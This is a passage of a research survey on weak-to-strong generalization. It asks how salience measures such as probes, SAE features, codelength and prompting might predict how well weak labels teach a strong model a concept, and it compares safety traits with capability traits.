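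This resembles weak-to-strong generalization, since the feature correctly classified mislabelled sentences. But it was no more accurate overall than the other probes, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. The three models that voted on the labels may also classify grammaticality much as Gemma does. With random label errors across all 113 datasets, SAE probes had no advantage.

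These results show that an ordinary probe can easily read a concept that has no good SAE feature. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, offer one explanation, which is that an SAE computes its features from the activations and reconstructs the activations imperfectly, so the features contain less information than the activations. The results do not show that prominence among SAE features is a bad measure of salience, since a measure need not be the best classifier.

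### Features that split, merge or appear by chance

A feature's prominence also depends on the other features in its dictionary. A larger dictionary can divide one concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If the eleven divided the original feature's activations equally, each would fire an eleventh as often, and San Francisco would seem much less prominent. A researcher could combine the eleven, but would first have to decide which features belong to the concept.

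Feature absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a specific feature fires in place of a general one, leaving the general feature inactive on some inputs where it should fire. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a comment contains a particular slur, and the activation extends 5 units along a toxicity direction and 5 along a perpendicular direction for that slur. Two features would have a total strength of 10. One feature pointing midway between the directions would reconstruct the same activation with a strength of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1, and so incur a smaller penalty. The toxicity feature may then fail to fire on some of the most obviously toxic comments.

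An SAE's features also depend on the random seed that sets its initial weights, so a feature that appears with one seed but not another is partly a product of the training run. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an SAE can function well without having reproducible features. Training several SAEs to check takes a lot of compute, but *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicts which features will recur from six statistics of a single run. On larger models in the same family, a classifier fitted on a 70-million-parameter model worked nearly as well as classifiers fitted on those larger models. A study of salience could use such a classifier to exclude features that are unlikely to recur.

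Korznikov and colleagues make a more basic objection. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts of the SAEs fixed at or kept close to random values. If the usual tests reliably show whether an SAE has found real features, these restricted SAEs should have failed them.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
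| Classification with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to model output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An SAE with tens of thousands of directions may have one that roughly matches almost any concept by chance. A good classification score for the best feature is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has isolated the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite a paper that applied SAEs to language models with random weights and still obtained interpretable features. One remedy, modeled on Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, is to repeat each measurement on a partly random SAE and report the difference.

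### Concepts nobody thought to label

A clear advantage of SAEs over most measures of salience is that the researcher does not have to name the concepts in advance. Peng and colleagues argue that this accounts for much of the disagreement about how useful SAEs are. In the large evaluations where SAEs did worse than simpler methods, the concept was chosen in advance, and the task was to detect it or make a model express it. SAEs have done better on open questions, such as which properties of a headline predict how many people will click on it. There they can produce candidates such as "memory or remembering" or "direct requests" that nobody had thought of beforehand.

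Competing features are a similar problem, because researchers can test only for the ones they think of. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that distinguished human text from ChatGPT text in one dataset with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. They then noticed that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

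They later found the same flaw with an ordinary probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most. SAEs were therefore not essential, but they made the search easier because their features already had descriptions. Before running a contest, a researcher could list the features that distinguish the two groups of examples and remove or balance those unrelated to the intended concept.

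Researchers have also used SAEs to study how fine-tuning changes a model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes a small Gemma assistant model on four tasks and identifies the features that each task disrupts. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) picks the feature with the highest average strength on a set of prompts, excluding generic tokens, and follows it through several kinds of alignment training. Both describe changes after they have happened, so neither tests whether a feature's prominence predicts what fine-tuning will do.

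### Descriptions in place of a dictionary

Interest in complete dictionaries of features has declined since 2024. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to more directly useful problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main aim for years was to break models down into interpretable parts and explain how the parts work together. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less.

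*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer method that replaces the SAE's dictionary with ordinary language. The method trains two copies of a language model together, one to write a short description of an activation and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The trained systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. They avoid the gaps in an SAE's dictionary because a description can mention anything that words can express.

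This suggests also measuring prominence by how often the descriptions mention a concept that nobody asked about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. They searched the descriptions for language names and found references to the language the model would switch to well before it switched.

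Counting mentions would have its own biases. The descriptions sometimes include false details, such as a king who does not appear in the text, although the general theme is usually right. The describing model first learns to imitate summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, so it may mention some concepts more often because Claude does. A comparison of toxicity and mathematical correctness would have to check whether one is simply more common in those summaries.

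Some researchers now question whether a sparse autoencoder is necessary at all. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the individual neurons of language models fire sparsely and that short descriptions can predict when they fire. In a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. If he is right, a researcher could measure the frequency, strength and influence of a model's own neurons, and the results would not depend on the size or seed of a dictionary.

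## Which measures predict success with weak labels

If salience explains weak-to-strong generalization, measuring a concept's salience before training should show how well weak labels will work for it. A direct test would take four steps:

1. Choose many concepts and one strong model.
2. Measure each concept's salience in that model in several ways, before the model sees any weak labels.
3. Train a fresh copy of the model on weak labels for each concept, and compute the PGR.
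4. For each measure, check whether the concepts with higher salience also have a higher PGR.

Spearman's correlation is a suitable statistic for the last step. It compares two rankings, and is 1 if they have the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The test needs a fair number of concepts, because with five, only a perfect match would be significant at the usual 5% level. With the 22 language tasks that Burns and colleagues used, a correlation of about 0.43 would be enough.

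Differences in the weak supervisor's accuracy across concepts could distort the result. A concept that is salient to the strong model may also be easy for the weak one, so the weak model's labels for it will contain fewer errors. A researcher could hold the supervisor's accuracy constant across concepts, or check whether salience predicts the performance gap recovered (PGR) better than the supervisor's accuracy does.

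The studies closest to this test each cover only part of it, and none of them compares several measures on the same concepts.

### Experiments that made a concept more salient

Burns and colleagues ran two experiments on salience. In the first, they trained linear probes on the strong model's final activations and compared them with fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy over a subset of their language tasks.

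| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on golden labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe on golden labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on golden labels | 82% |

Before any fine-tuning, a probe fell 10 points short of full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 6 points of that gap, so it made the true concept easier to read out even though some of the labels were wrong. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the answers of a model fine-tuned on weak labels alone, which means the model's activations contained more information about the true concept than its answers did.

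This result suggests that salience is partly an effect of training on weak labels as well as a condition for its success. The published figures are averages, so they don't show whether salience predicts the PGR, that is, whether weak labels worked best on the tasks that had the best probes before training. The probes also read only the last layer, so some concepts may have been easier to read out from other layers.

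Measuring salience after training would not replace measuring it before, because a feature can become easier to extract while the model uses it less. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used codelength to measure how easily a classifier could extract two misleading features, word overlap and negation, from trained models. Training methods meant to reduce a model's reliance on such features made them easier to extract.

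In the second experiment, Burns and colleagues tried to raise salience before training on weak labels. The task was to predict which of several ChatGPT replies people preferred, and training on weak labels usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. They first trained the strong model to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without telling it which replies people had preferred. This built on an earlier finding that a model trained on the text of online reviews comes to represent sentiment prominently.

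This extra step, which they call generative fine-tuning, raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The team gave the same extra training to the copy that learned from golden labels, so the gain is not just the result of a better model. When they also stopped training at the best moment, which they needed golden labels to identify, the PGR reached about 30% to 40%.

This evidence comes closest to showing that salience causes success with weak labels, because the researchers changed the model while keeping the task the same. But they did not measure how salient human preferences were before and after the generative fine-tuning. The fine-tuning may only have made the model familiar with the format of the conversations. Some of the replies may also have come from people or stronger models, which would have given the model examples of good answers. Training a probe for human preferences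 at both points would show whether their salience had changed.

### Codelength as a predictor when the labels are correct

As the first section explained, Lovering and colleagues compared the codelengths of a true feature, which always matches the label, and a misleading one, which usually does. They predicted the outcome of training from the ratio of the two:

relative codelength = (codelength of the misleading feature) / (codelength of the true feature)

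A value above 1 means that the true feature is easier to learn. A model with a higher value is predicted to need fewer counterexamples, which are training examples where the misleading feature is present but the true one is not.

The experiments on pretrained language models used the task of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one pair of features, the true feature was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the misleading feature was that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is a counterexample, because "lawyer" is singular but the sentence is ungrammatical. There were 20 such pairs, and counterexamples made up between 0% and 50% of the training data.

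Lovering and colleagues then computed Spearman's correlation between relative codelength and the fine-tuned model's average test score. The correlation was 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5. For a simpler network that started only from pretrained word vectors, it was 0.14. That network needed counterexamples in half its training data for most pairs, regardless of their codelengths.

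Relative codelength predicted the results better than the codelength of either feature alone. This supports treating salience as a comparison between concepts, and suggests that ranking concepts by scoring each one separately may be misleading.

Lovering and colleagues present codelength as a probing measure, but they train all of the classifier's parameters to compute it, so their measure is closer to the codelength used in EDL than to that of a linear probe. Computing it also resembles the training whose outcome it is meant to predict, which makes the prediction less impressive than if the two procedures were unrelated. They add that they have not established a causal relationship.

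The pattern also appears in reinforcement learning. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. They created the features mainly by adding a few characters or words to the start of each review. A separate model scored the sentiment of each continuation, and GPT-2 earned a high reward for positive text if the prompt had the true feature and for negative text if it did not.

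| True feature | Misleading feature | Codelength, misleading | Codelength, true | Relative codelength | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Opening hyphen | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating | The word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 1% |
| Opening hyphen | Even number of spaces | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | 0% |

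The last column gives the share of training prompts that had to be counterexamples before GPT-2 earned a high reward on new counterexamples.

In the first row, the hyphen has a codelength of 171 bits and the even number of spaces has a codelength of 907 bits. The relative codelength is 171/907, or 0.19, so the true feature, the even number of spaces, takes more than five times as many bits to learn. GPT-2 should therefore follow the hyphen unless it sees many counterexamples, and it needed them in half the prompts. In the last row, the two features switch roles, and GPT-2 correctly followed the hyphen without any counterexamples.

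The 50% figure probably makes GPT-2 look better than it is. With so many counterexamples, its reward dropped sharply on prompts that had both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, which does well on counterexamples. If so, it may never have learned to use the number of spaces.

The study is also hard to apply to concepts such as honesty. It used only GPT-2 models, tested one misleading feature at a time, and left out training runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature. Hyphens and spaces are also much simpler than the concepts that matter for safety. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of text-retrieval models, cites 2022 work on a socially important feature, gender. In that work, how easily gender could be extracted from language models predicted their gender bias, both in working out whom a word refers to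 and in classifying biographies.

The more basic difference from weak supervision is that the true feature never conflicted with the training signal in these experiments. Weak labels sometimes conflict with the true feature, so to learn it, the strong model has to follow a concept that fits the labels less closely than the supervisor's own rule does.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* shows that networks can rely too much on a feature that is strong in the input. In one experiment with artificial data, one feature matched the label 90% of the time, and another matched it 85% of the time but was 64 times as strong. The network relied on the second feature more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding one hidden layer produced it, and further layers increased it. A linear probe trained on weak labels might therefore follow the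 supervisor's rule in cases where a fine-tuned network would follow the true concept.

### The salience of the supervisor's errors

The PGR can change greatly while the concept stays the same. Burns and colleagues showed this by starting with golden labels and flipping as many as the weak supervisor had got wrong. They chose which labels to flip in several ways:

- at random
- on the longest texts, or on the shortest
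- where a strong model trained on golden labels was least confident
- where that model was most confidently correct

The concept, the texts and the number of errors were the same in each case, but the PGR varied widely. A measure of the concept's salience would have given the same value each time, so it could not have predicted the differences.

In an experiment with science questions, how much students improved on their labels depended on the kind of error in those labels. Burns and colleagues trained all the classifiers on one model's activations. The supervisors received only the first part of each list of activations, while the students received the whole list, so a student could reproduce its supervisor's rule exactly. The students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. When the labels instead had the same number of random errors, the students became much more accurate than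 their labels.

The team then combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that saw 300 of the activations. The student roughly recovered the supervisor's accuracy before the flips. It removed the random errors, which it could not predict, but kept the supervisor's predictable ones.

In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt stating which answer the supervisor had given. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. A training method that reinforces the student's own confident predictions had reached about 0.8 on the original tasks, but it reached only 0.046 here. The true concept may have been as salient as before, but the supervisor's answer had become much more salient.

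In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to learn those errors. One explanation is that a small model's mistakes are not salient to a much larger one.

The length of training also affects which errors the student learns. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. With unlimited weak labels, a student that fitted them perfectly would copy its supervisor and have a PGR of 0. A measure of salience that predicts the PGR after a short training run might therefore not predict it after a long one.

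These results seem to conflict with those for ICM, whose labels worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. The conflict may come from differences in the number of labels and the source of the errors. Random errors tend to cancel out when a student trains on thousands of labels, but they do more damage in a prompt with fewer examples. ICM's errors also came from the strong model's own concept of the task, while a weak supervisor's errors come from a different model.

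Codelength can measure how salient the errors are. Suppose a supervisor gets 20% of 1,000 labels wrong. A strong model that could predict every true label, but not which labels the supervisor got wrong, would need about 0.72 bits per label to encode the weak labels, or 722 bits in total. If the model needs only 500 bits, it must be predicting some of the errors. The test requires the supervisor's error rate, which a researcher could estimate from a small sample of golden labels.

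### The overlap between supervisor and student

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) derives a measure of which errors a student picks up from its supervisor. The theory models fine-tuning as training a linear model on fixed activations. It includes only the principal components, the directions along which a model's activations vary most, because what a model learns from the remaining directions has little effect on its predictions for new texts.

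For n texts, they build a matrix for each model:

P = (K/n) × (K/n + βI)⁻¹

K contains the similarity between every pair of texts, computed from the principal components. I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of regularization. Multiplying a list of labels by P keeps the part that the model's principal components can express and removes most of the rest.

Let P_w be the matrix for the weak supervisor, P_s the matrix for the strong student, and y the list of golden labels. The main theorem states that

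prediction gap ≈ |P_s (I − P_w) y|² / n

The prediction gap is the average squared difference between the predictions of a student trained on weak labels and one trained on golden labels. In the formula, (I − P_w) y is the part of the golden labels that the supervisor cannot express, which causes its errors. Multiplying by P_s keeps only the errors that the student can express, which it learns and repeats on new texts.

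A simple case shows how the student can correct the other errors. Suppose the supervisor's input is the correct label y mixed with unrelated noise z, where y and z each have a variance of 1. If y accounts for 60% of the input's variance, the supervisor's best prediction of y is 0.6y + 0.49z. Its error is 0.4y − 0.49z, with a mean square of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

The student's only principal component follows y. On new texts, the student reproduces the first part of the error but not the second, so its mean squared error is 0.16. It still fits the weak labels almost perfectly during training because it memorizes the noise using minor directions in its activations, which hardly affect its predictions for new texts.

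To get a measure that needs no labels, Xue and colleagues remove y from the formula. They calculate how large P_s (I − P_w) could make the result for any list of labels of a given size. A small value means that the student can express little of what the supervisor misses. They tested this measure in three experiments, each with one strong student and many weak supervisors:

- 150 small networks supervised a larger one in predicting properties of molecules.
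- 22 text-embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, supervised a stronger one on two sets of moral judgements.
- 28 small language models supervised Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension. This experiment fine-tuned the whole student.

The last two experiments used 52 language models, including the two students. In all three experiments, the measure had a strong rank correlation with the student's error. Among the smaller supervisors in the Qwen experiment, the measure predicted the student's error well, while the size of the supervisor's activations hardly did.

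The main results for Qwen are probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the best settings separately for each dataset, which requires knowing how well the students performed. With less favorable settings, the correlation could fall to about 0.6, which would still be useful for prediction.

The measure can help a researcher choose a supervisor, but it can't show which concept is safer to teach with weak labels. It uses no labels, so it gives the same value for every concept on the same texts. For example, if one supervisor labels a set of comments for toxicity and then for sexual explicitness, the overlap between the two models' fixed activations is the same both times.

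The experiments also used the measure to predict the student's error instead of the PGR. A more accurate supervisor tends to produce a more accurate student anyway, so some of the correlation may reflect the supervisors' general quality. Xue and colleagues suggest extending the measure to particular topics, using directions in the activations for concepts such as honesty. Another option is to keep y in the formula, which would require golden labels but would account for both the concept and the supervisor's errors.

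### A theory of how weak labels bring out a feature

In most of their analysis, Xue and colleagues treat the student's activations as fixed, whereas the probe experiment showed that fine-tuning on weak labels can change them. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published a theory of this change in May 2026. It concerns small networks with two layers and makes several strong assumptions:

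- The correct score for a text is a sum of parts, one for each task. Each part depends on a single direction in the space that represents the texts.
- Pretraining has narrowed the direction for each task down to a small region of that space, but has not identified the direction itself. The whole space has d dimensions and the region has s.
- The strong model has separate groups of neurons for separate tasks.
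- The weak supervisor has already learned the direction for the target task almost exactly.
- The strong model generates its own training texts, and nearly all of them lie in the region for the target task.

Under these and some more technical assumptions, the student learns the right direction in roughly s^(3/2) training steps, no matter how large d is. Awano and Suzuki checked this on artificial data with d = 1,024 and s = 128, for which s^(3/2) is about 1,450. Within 10,000 steps, target-task neurons that met the theory's starting conditions reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect. Neurons for a second task kept an alignment of about 1 with their own direction.

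Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels did much worse in this simulation. The target neurons had not converged after 20 million steps, and many of the neurons for the second task had turned towards the target direction. But this comparison does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones, because only the student with weak labels used texts from the right region, and it also learned from mathematically transformed labels.

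The theory suggests that salience could mean how far pretraining has narrowed down a concept. When s is smaller, the student needs fewer steps to find the direction. Awano and Suzuki also suggest that generative fine-tuning helped in the experiment with ChatGPT replies because it makes the strong model's texts more relevant to the target task. They warn that this fine-tuning could also draw neurons for other tasks into the target region, which might damage other abilities.

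However, the theory does not explain how a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes on the target task. The supervisor's errors and the share of irrelevant texts limit the guaranteed accuracy of the student's direction, and the theorem requires all of them to be small, at most around 1/√s (about 0.09 in the simulation). Awano and Suzuki count the student as better than its supervisor because it also keeps abilities that the supervisor never had, whereas a positive PGR requires the student to be more accurate on the task itself.

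### Comparing the evidence for each measure

The most relevant evidence on prompting is a trend across model sizes. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger models were more accurate when prompted, and larger students also had a higher PGR on language tasks. But many abilities improve with size, so the trend does not show that prompting accuracy predicts the PGR for a given model. On chess puzzles, the PGR fell as students grew, although the GPT-4 models could solve many puzzles from a prompt alone.

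The table grades the evidence that each measure predicts success with weak labels. A low grade means the studies provide little relevant evidence, and the measure may still work.

| Measure | Most relevant evidence | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Fine-tuning on weak labels made true concepts easier to read out (Burns and colleagues) | Averages only, with no comparison between concepts | Weak |
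| Fine-tuning cost | Relative codelength predicted which feature a model used (Lovering and colleagues; Cruz and colleagues) | Correct labels, simple features and older models | Moderate but indirect |
| Prompting | Accuracy and PGR both rose with model size on language tasks (Burns and colleagues) | Model size could explain both | Weak |
| Label-free recovery | ICM's errors did less harm than random ones (Wen and colleagues) | No comparison with the PGR | Very weak |
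| SAE features | On one dataset, a single feature corrected many wrong labels (Kantamneni and colleagues) | No advantage with random errors on 113 datasets | Very weak |

Codelength has the best evidence because Lovering and colleagues measured it separately and compared it with the results for many pairs of features. Their evidence may not apply to other measures of fine-tuning effort, such as the number of trained weights or the length of the shortest program. EDL is closely related to codelength, but it subtracts the final loss, which could change the ranking of concepts.

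Much of the data for a direct test already exists. A researcher could take EleutherAI's PGRs for 21 datasets and add codelengths, prompting scores and label-free results before looking at how they relate. The codelengths should be measured for both the supervisor's labels and the true concept.

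## How safety traits and capability traits rank

The conjecture about weak labels matters most for safety traits, because developers will want future models to be honest and harmless even where nobody can check their work. Imperfect human labels may be enough to teach honesty and harmlessness if these concepts are more salient than capability traits such as mathematical correctness. But if they are less salient, weak labels could produce a model that is good at mathematics but has learned only an approximation of what people meant by "honest".

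### Reasons to expect either order

Safety traits could be more salient because people write so much about conduct. They often praise or blame others in news reports, novels, court judgments and online arguments, and a model has to anticipate those judgments to predict this text well. Far less text discusses whether a particular chess move is the best one. Burns and colleagues add that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked.

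Safety traits could also be less salient than capability traits because they are vague and contested. People disagree about whether a joke is harmful, for example, but not about the answer to a sum. Approval also tends to go with politeness, confidence and popularity, so the model has many competing features. And a supervisor's mistakes about conduct may be common opinions that the student knows well and can easily copy, while a small model's arithmetic mistakes are probably harder to copy.

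Trait names can hide further differences. Burns and colleagues define honesty as a model reporting what it believes, and truthfulness as what it reports being true. Datasets such as TruthfulQA label truthfulness. A model that believes a common misconception and repeats it is honest by this definition but scores badly on such a dataset.

### Performance gap recovered by type of task

Burns and colleagues ran experiments on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles and on comparisons between ChatGPT replies. The table shows how much of the performance gap weak labels recovered in each.

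| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student | What raised the PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | Reinforcing the student's confident predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when supervisor and student are close in size | PGR falls | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
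| ChatGPT replies | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change | Generative fine-tuning |

Language tasks appear to rank highest, followed by chess and then human preferences, though the order of language and chess depends on the size gap between supervisor and student. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on language tasks was about 25%, less than chess reached when the two models were similar in size. Reinforcing the student's confident predictions raised the language figure to nearly 80%.

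The language tasks have two possible answers, while a chess model has to write the best next move and can be wrong in many ways. OpenAI had included chess games in pretraining, but only from players rated 1800 or higher, who did not always find the best move. The move a good player would typically make is therefore a competing feature, and a weak supervisor's labels may do little to rule it out.

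The training procedures differed too. Burns and colleagues trained for two passes through the data on language tasks, five on chess and one on the ChatGPT replies. They used early stopping only on the language tasks, ending training when accuracy on held-out weak labels stopped improving. Their figures suggest that early stopping added about 5 percentage points to the language PGR, which is too little to explain why PGR was so much higher on language tasks than on the ChatGPT replies.

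These results do not rank safety traits against capability traits. Four of the 22 language tasks are ethical judgments, about justice, duty, virtue and which of two situations is more pleasant. The rest cover subjects such as science, grammar and sentiment. OpenAI replaced the dataset names with numbers in its published charts, so readers cannot tell whether results were better or worse on the ethical tasks than on the others.

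The ChatGPT comparisons also mix safety with other qualities. In reward modelling, a model learns to predict which of several replies a person preferred, and developers then train an assistant to produce replies that score well. A person may prefer a reply because it is correct, clear, detailed, friendly or safe. The data also came from several collections, whose labellers may have had different instructions. A PGR of 10% could mean that harmlessness is not salient, or that the model cannot tell from weak labels how people weigh all these qualities. Burns and colleagues list the gap between these results and those on language tasks as an open question.

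### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues compared safety and capability within a single assistant, starting from the base model of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs of replies. They prompted the model to judge whether one reply was more helpful, harmless and honest than the other, and generated labels with a version of ICM adapted to long texts. They then fine-tuned the base model into a reward model on these labels, and trained another reward model on the human labels that Anthropic uses for its products.

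The team then used each reward model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and instruction following. They compared the two assistants on prompts from RewardBench, a public test set, and scored the answers with a reward model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus. The assistant trained from ICM labels did about as well on average as the one trained from human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. It also learned faster, 2.5 times as fast on the chat prompts.

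Wen and colleagues suspect that this result arises because human labels are better on tasks with clear answers, though it could also mean that safety is more salient to the base model than mathematics. The scores compare ICM with people, so they depend on how accurate people are. Suppose human labels are right 95% of the time on mathematics and 75% on safety, while ICM labels are right 90% and 85% of the time. ICM would then beat people on safety and lose to them on mathematics, even though its own labels were more accurate on mathematics. Having experts check a sample of both sets of labels would show whether this kind of effect occurred.

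The smaller ICM experiments have the same problem, because only Alpaca used labels from single human annotators for comparison, while the other tasks used golden labels.

Wen and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, using the same outside labeller for every task. They fine-tuned Llama models on the majority vote of ten answers from GPT-4o. Accuracy was 3 points lower than with golden labels on mathematical correctness and 10 points lower on truthfulness. With ICM labels, it was 1.1 points lower on both. Truthfulness therefore looks considerably harder to bring out than mathematics with GPT-4o's labels, but just as easy with ICM's. GPT-4o may share some of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about, and Llama could have learned them from GPT-4o's labels. However, GPT-4o is not a weak supervisor in the usual sense, and its own accuracy probably differed between the tasks.

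### Small studies of safety, toxicity and fairness

A few researchers have trained models directly on weak labels for safety traits. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) used early GPT models. For safety, GPT-2 small labelled prompts as safe or unsafe, and GPT-2 medium learned from those labels. GPT-2 small scored 0.725, GPT-2 medium scored 0.750 and the ceiling was 0.863, so the PGR was 0.18.

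For toxicity, the models continued passages of web text, and an automatic tool rated how toxic the continuations were. The average rating, where lower is better, was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. The PGR is therefore 0.037/0.059, or 0.63. Ye and colleagues report 0.373 instead, which is the share of the gap that remained.

On the corrected figures, avoiding toxic text ranks well above recognizing unsafe prompts. But the tasks differ in almost every respect, including what the models had to produce and where the prompts came from. Ye and colleagues took the unsafe prompts from two public datasets and had ChatGPT write safe ones, so a classifier could partly rely on differences in style. On legal reasoning, the capability trait in the study, students again did better than their supervisors. All the models were tiny by current standards, and a trait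 that is not salient to GPT-2 may be salient to a larger model.

The study also shows that PGR can fall while accuracy rises. Combining several supervisors by voting raised the student's safety score from 0.750 to 0.754, but it raised the supervisors' score slightly more, so the PGR fell from 0.181 to 0.174.

In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied fairness, privacy and robustness, mostly with a 14-million-parameter model supervising a 410-million-parameter one. Their fairness task was to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured unfairness as the difference between the share of men and the share of women who the model predicted would earn more than that.

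With ordinary training, the student was no fairer than its supervisor. Adding a fairness penalty to the supervisor's training made both models fairer, but the student surpassed the supervisor only when its own training also included the penalty. Students handled sentences in an unfamiliar style, such as Shakespearean English, better than their supervisors did, whether or not training included a penalty meant to improve this.

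These results don't show that fairness is less salient than robustness, because the student learned fairness from the penalty and not from the weak labels. The labels recorded only whether each person had a high income. The penalty used each person's recorded sex to discourage predictions that varied with it.

Labels are even less able to bring out the concept of privacy. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured how much of its training emails a model would reproduce when given the opening words. With privacy protection in both models, the student reproduced 26% of the text and the supervisor 14%. Larger models memorize more, and even the strong model trained on the original data was no more private than the supervisor. So there was no performance gap to recover, and PGR isn't meaningful here.

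### Helpfulness compared with harmlessness

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, keeping the task format fixed and changing the trait. They trained reward models on three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Helpfulness depends more on correctness and skill than harmlessness does, though it is not a pure capability trait. A 1B-parameter Llama model supervised an 8B one, and a 1.7B Qwen model supervised an 8B one.

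For Llama, ordinary training on weak labels gave PGRs of 32%, 99% and 73% on the helpfulness datasets and 123%, 146% and 56% on the harmlessness datasets. The average is higher for harmlessness, but the ranges overlap. All six figures are far above the 10% that Burns and colleagues found for ChatGPT replies. One likely reason is that the Llama students had already been trained as assistants, which may have made both traits salient.

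The PGRs for Qwen are too erratic to use. On one harmlessness dataset, the PGR was about 1,000% because the student beat its supervisor by 0.8 points when the supervisor's gap to the ceiling was less than 0.1 points. The raw gain (the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's) is more stable, so the table averages it over the three datasets for each trait. The table separately shows the results when Le and colleagues tested each student on the other two datasets for the same trait.

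| Models and test data | Helpfulness: average gain in points | Harmlessness: average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, same dataset as in training | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama, other datasets | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen, same dataset as in training | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen, other datasets | 2.6 | 1.5 |

In both model families, harmlessness ranks higher on familiar data and helpfulness ranks higher on unfamiliar data. With only three datasets per trait, the differences could be due to chance, but the reversal suggests that a single test set isn't enough to rank the traits. It also fits the earlier finding that probes for harmful replies transfer imperfectly between kinds of conversation. "Harmlessness" may cover several concepts that each dataset represents differently.

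On other datasets, students fell an average of 6.4 points short of the ceiling. Le and colleagues attribute only about 1.2 points of this to weak supervision, and most of the shortfall remained when students trained on golden labels.

Le and colleagues also tried penalizing large changes from the student's original activations. For Llama, this raised the PGR on all six datasets, for example from 32% to 67% on one helpfulness dataset and from 56% to 78% on one harmlessness dataset. The penalty probably would not help if the original activations did not already represent the traits, so this result supports the view that weak labels bring out existing concepts. It does not show which trait is more salient, because the penalty helped with both.

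### Harmlessness over the course of pretraining

Results from base models are more relevant to the conjecture. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints saved during pretraining, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. They trained only a linear layer on top of each checkpoint to predict preferences about harmlessness and helpfulness. The labels came from a related model with about 1 billion parameters.

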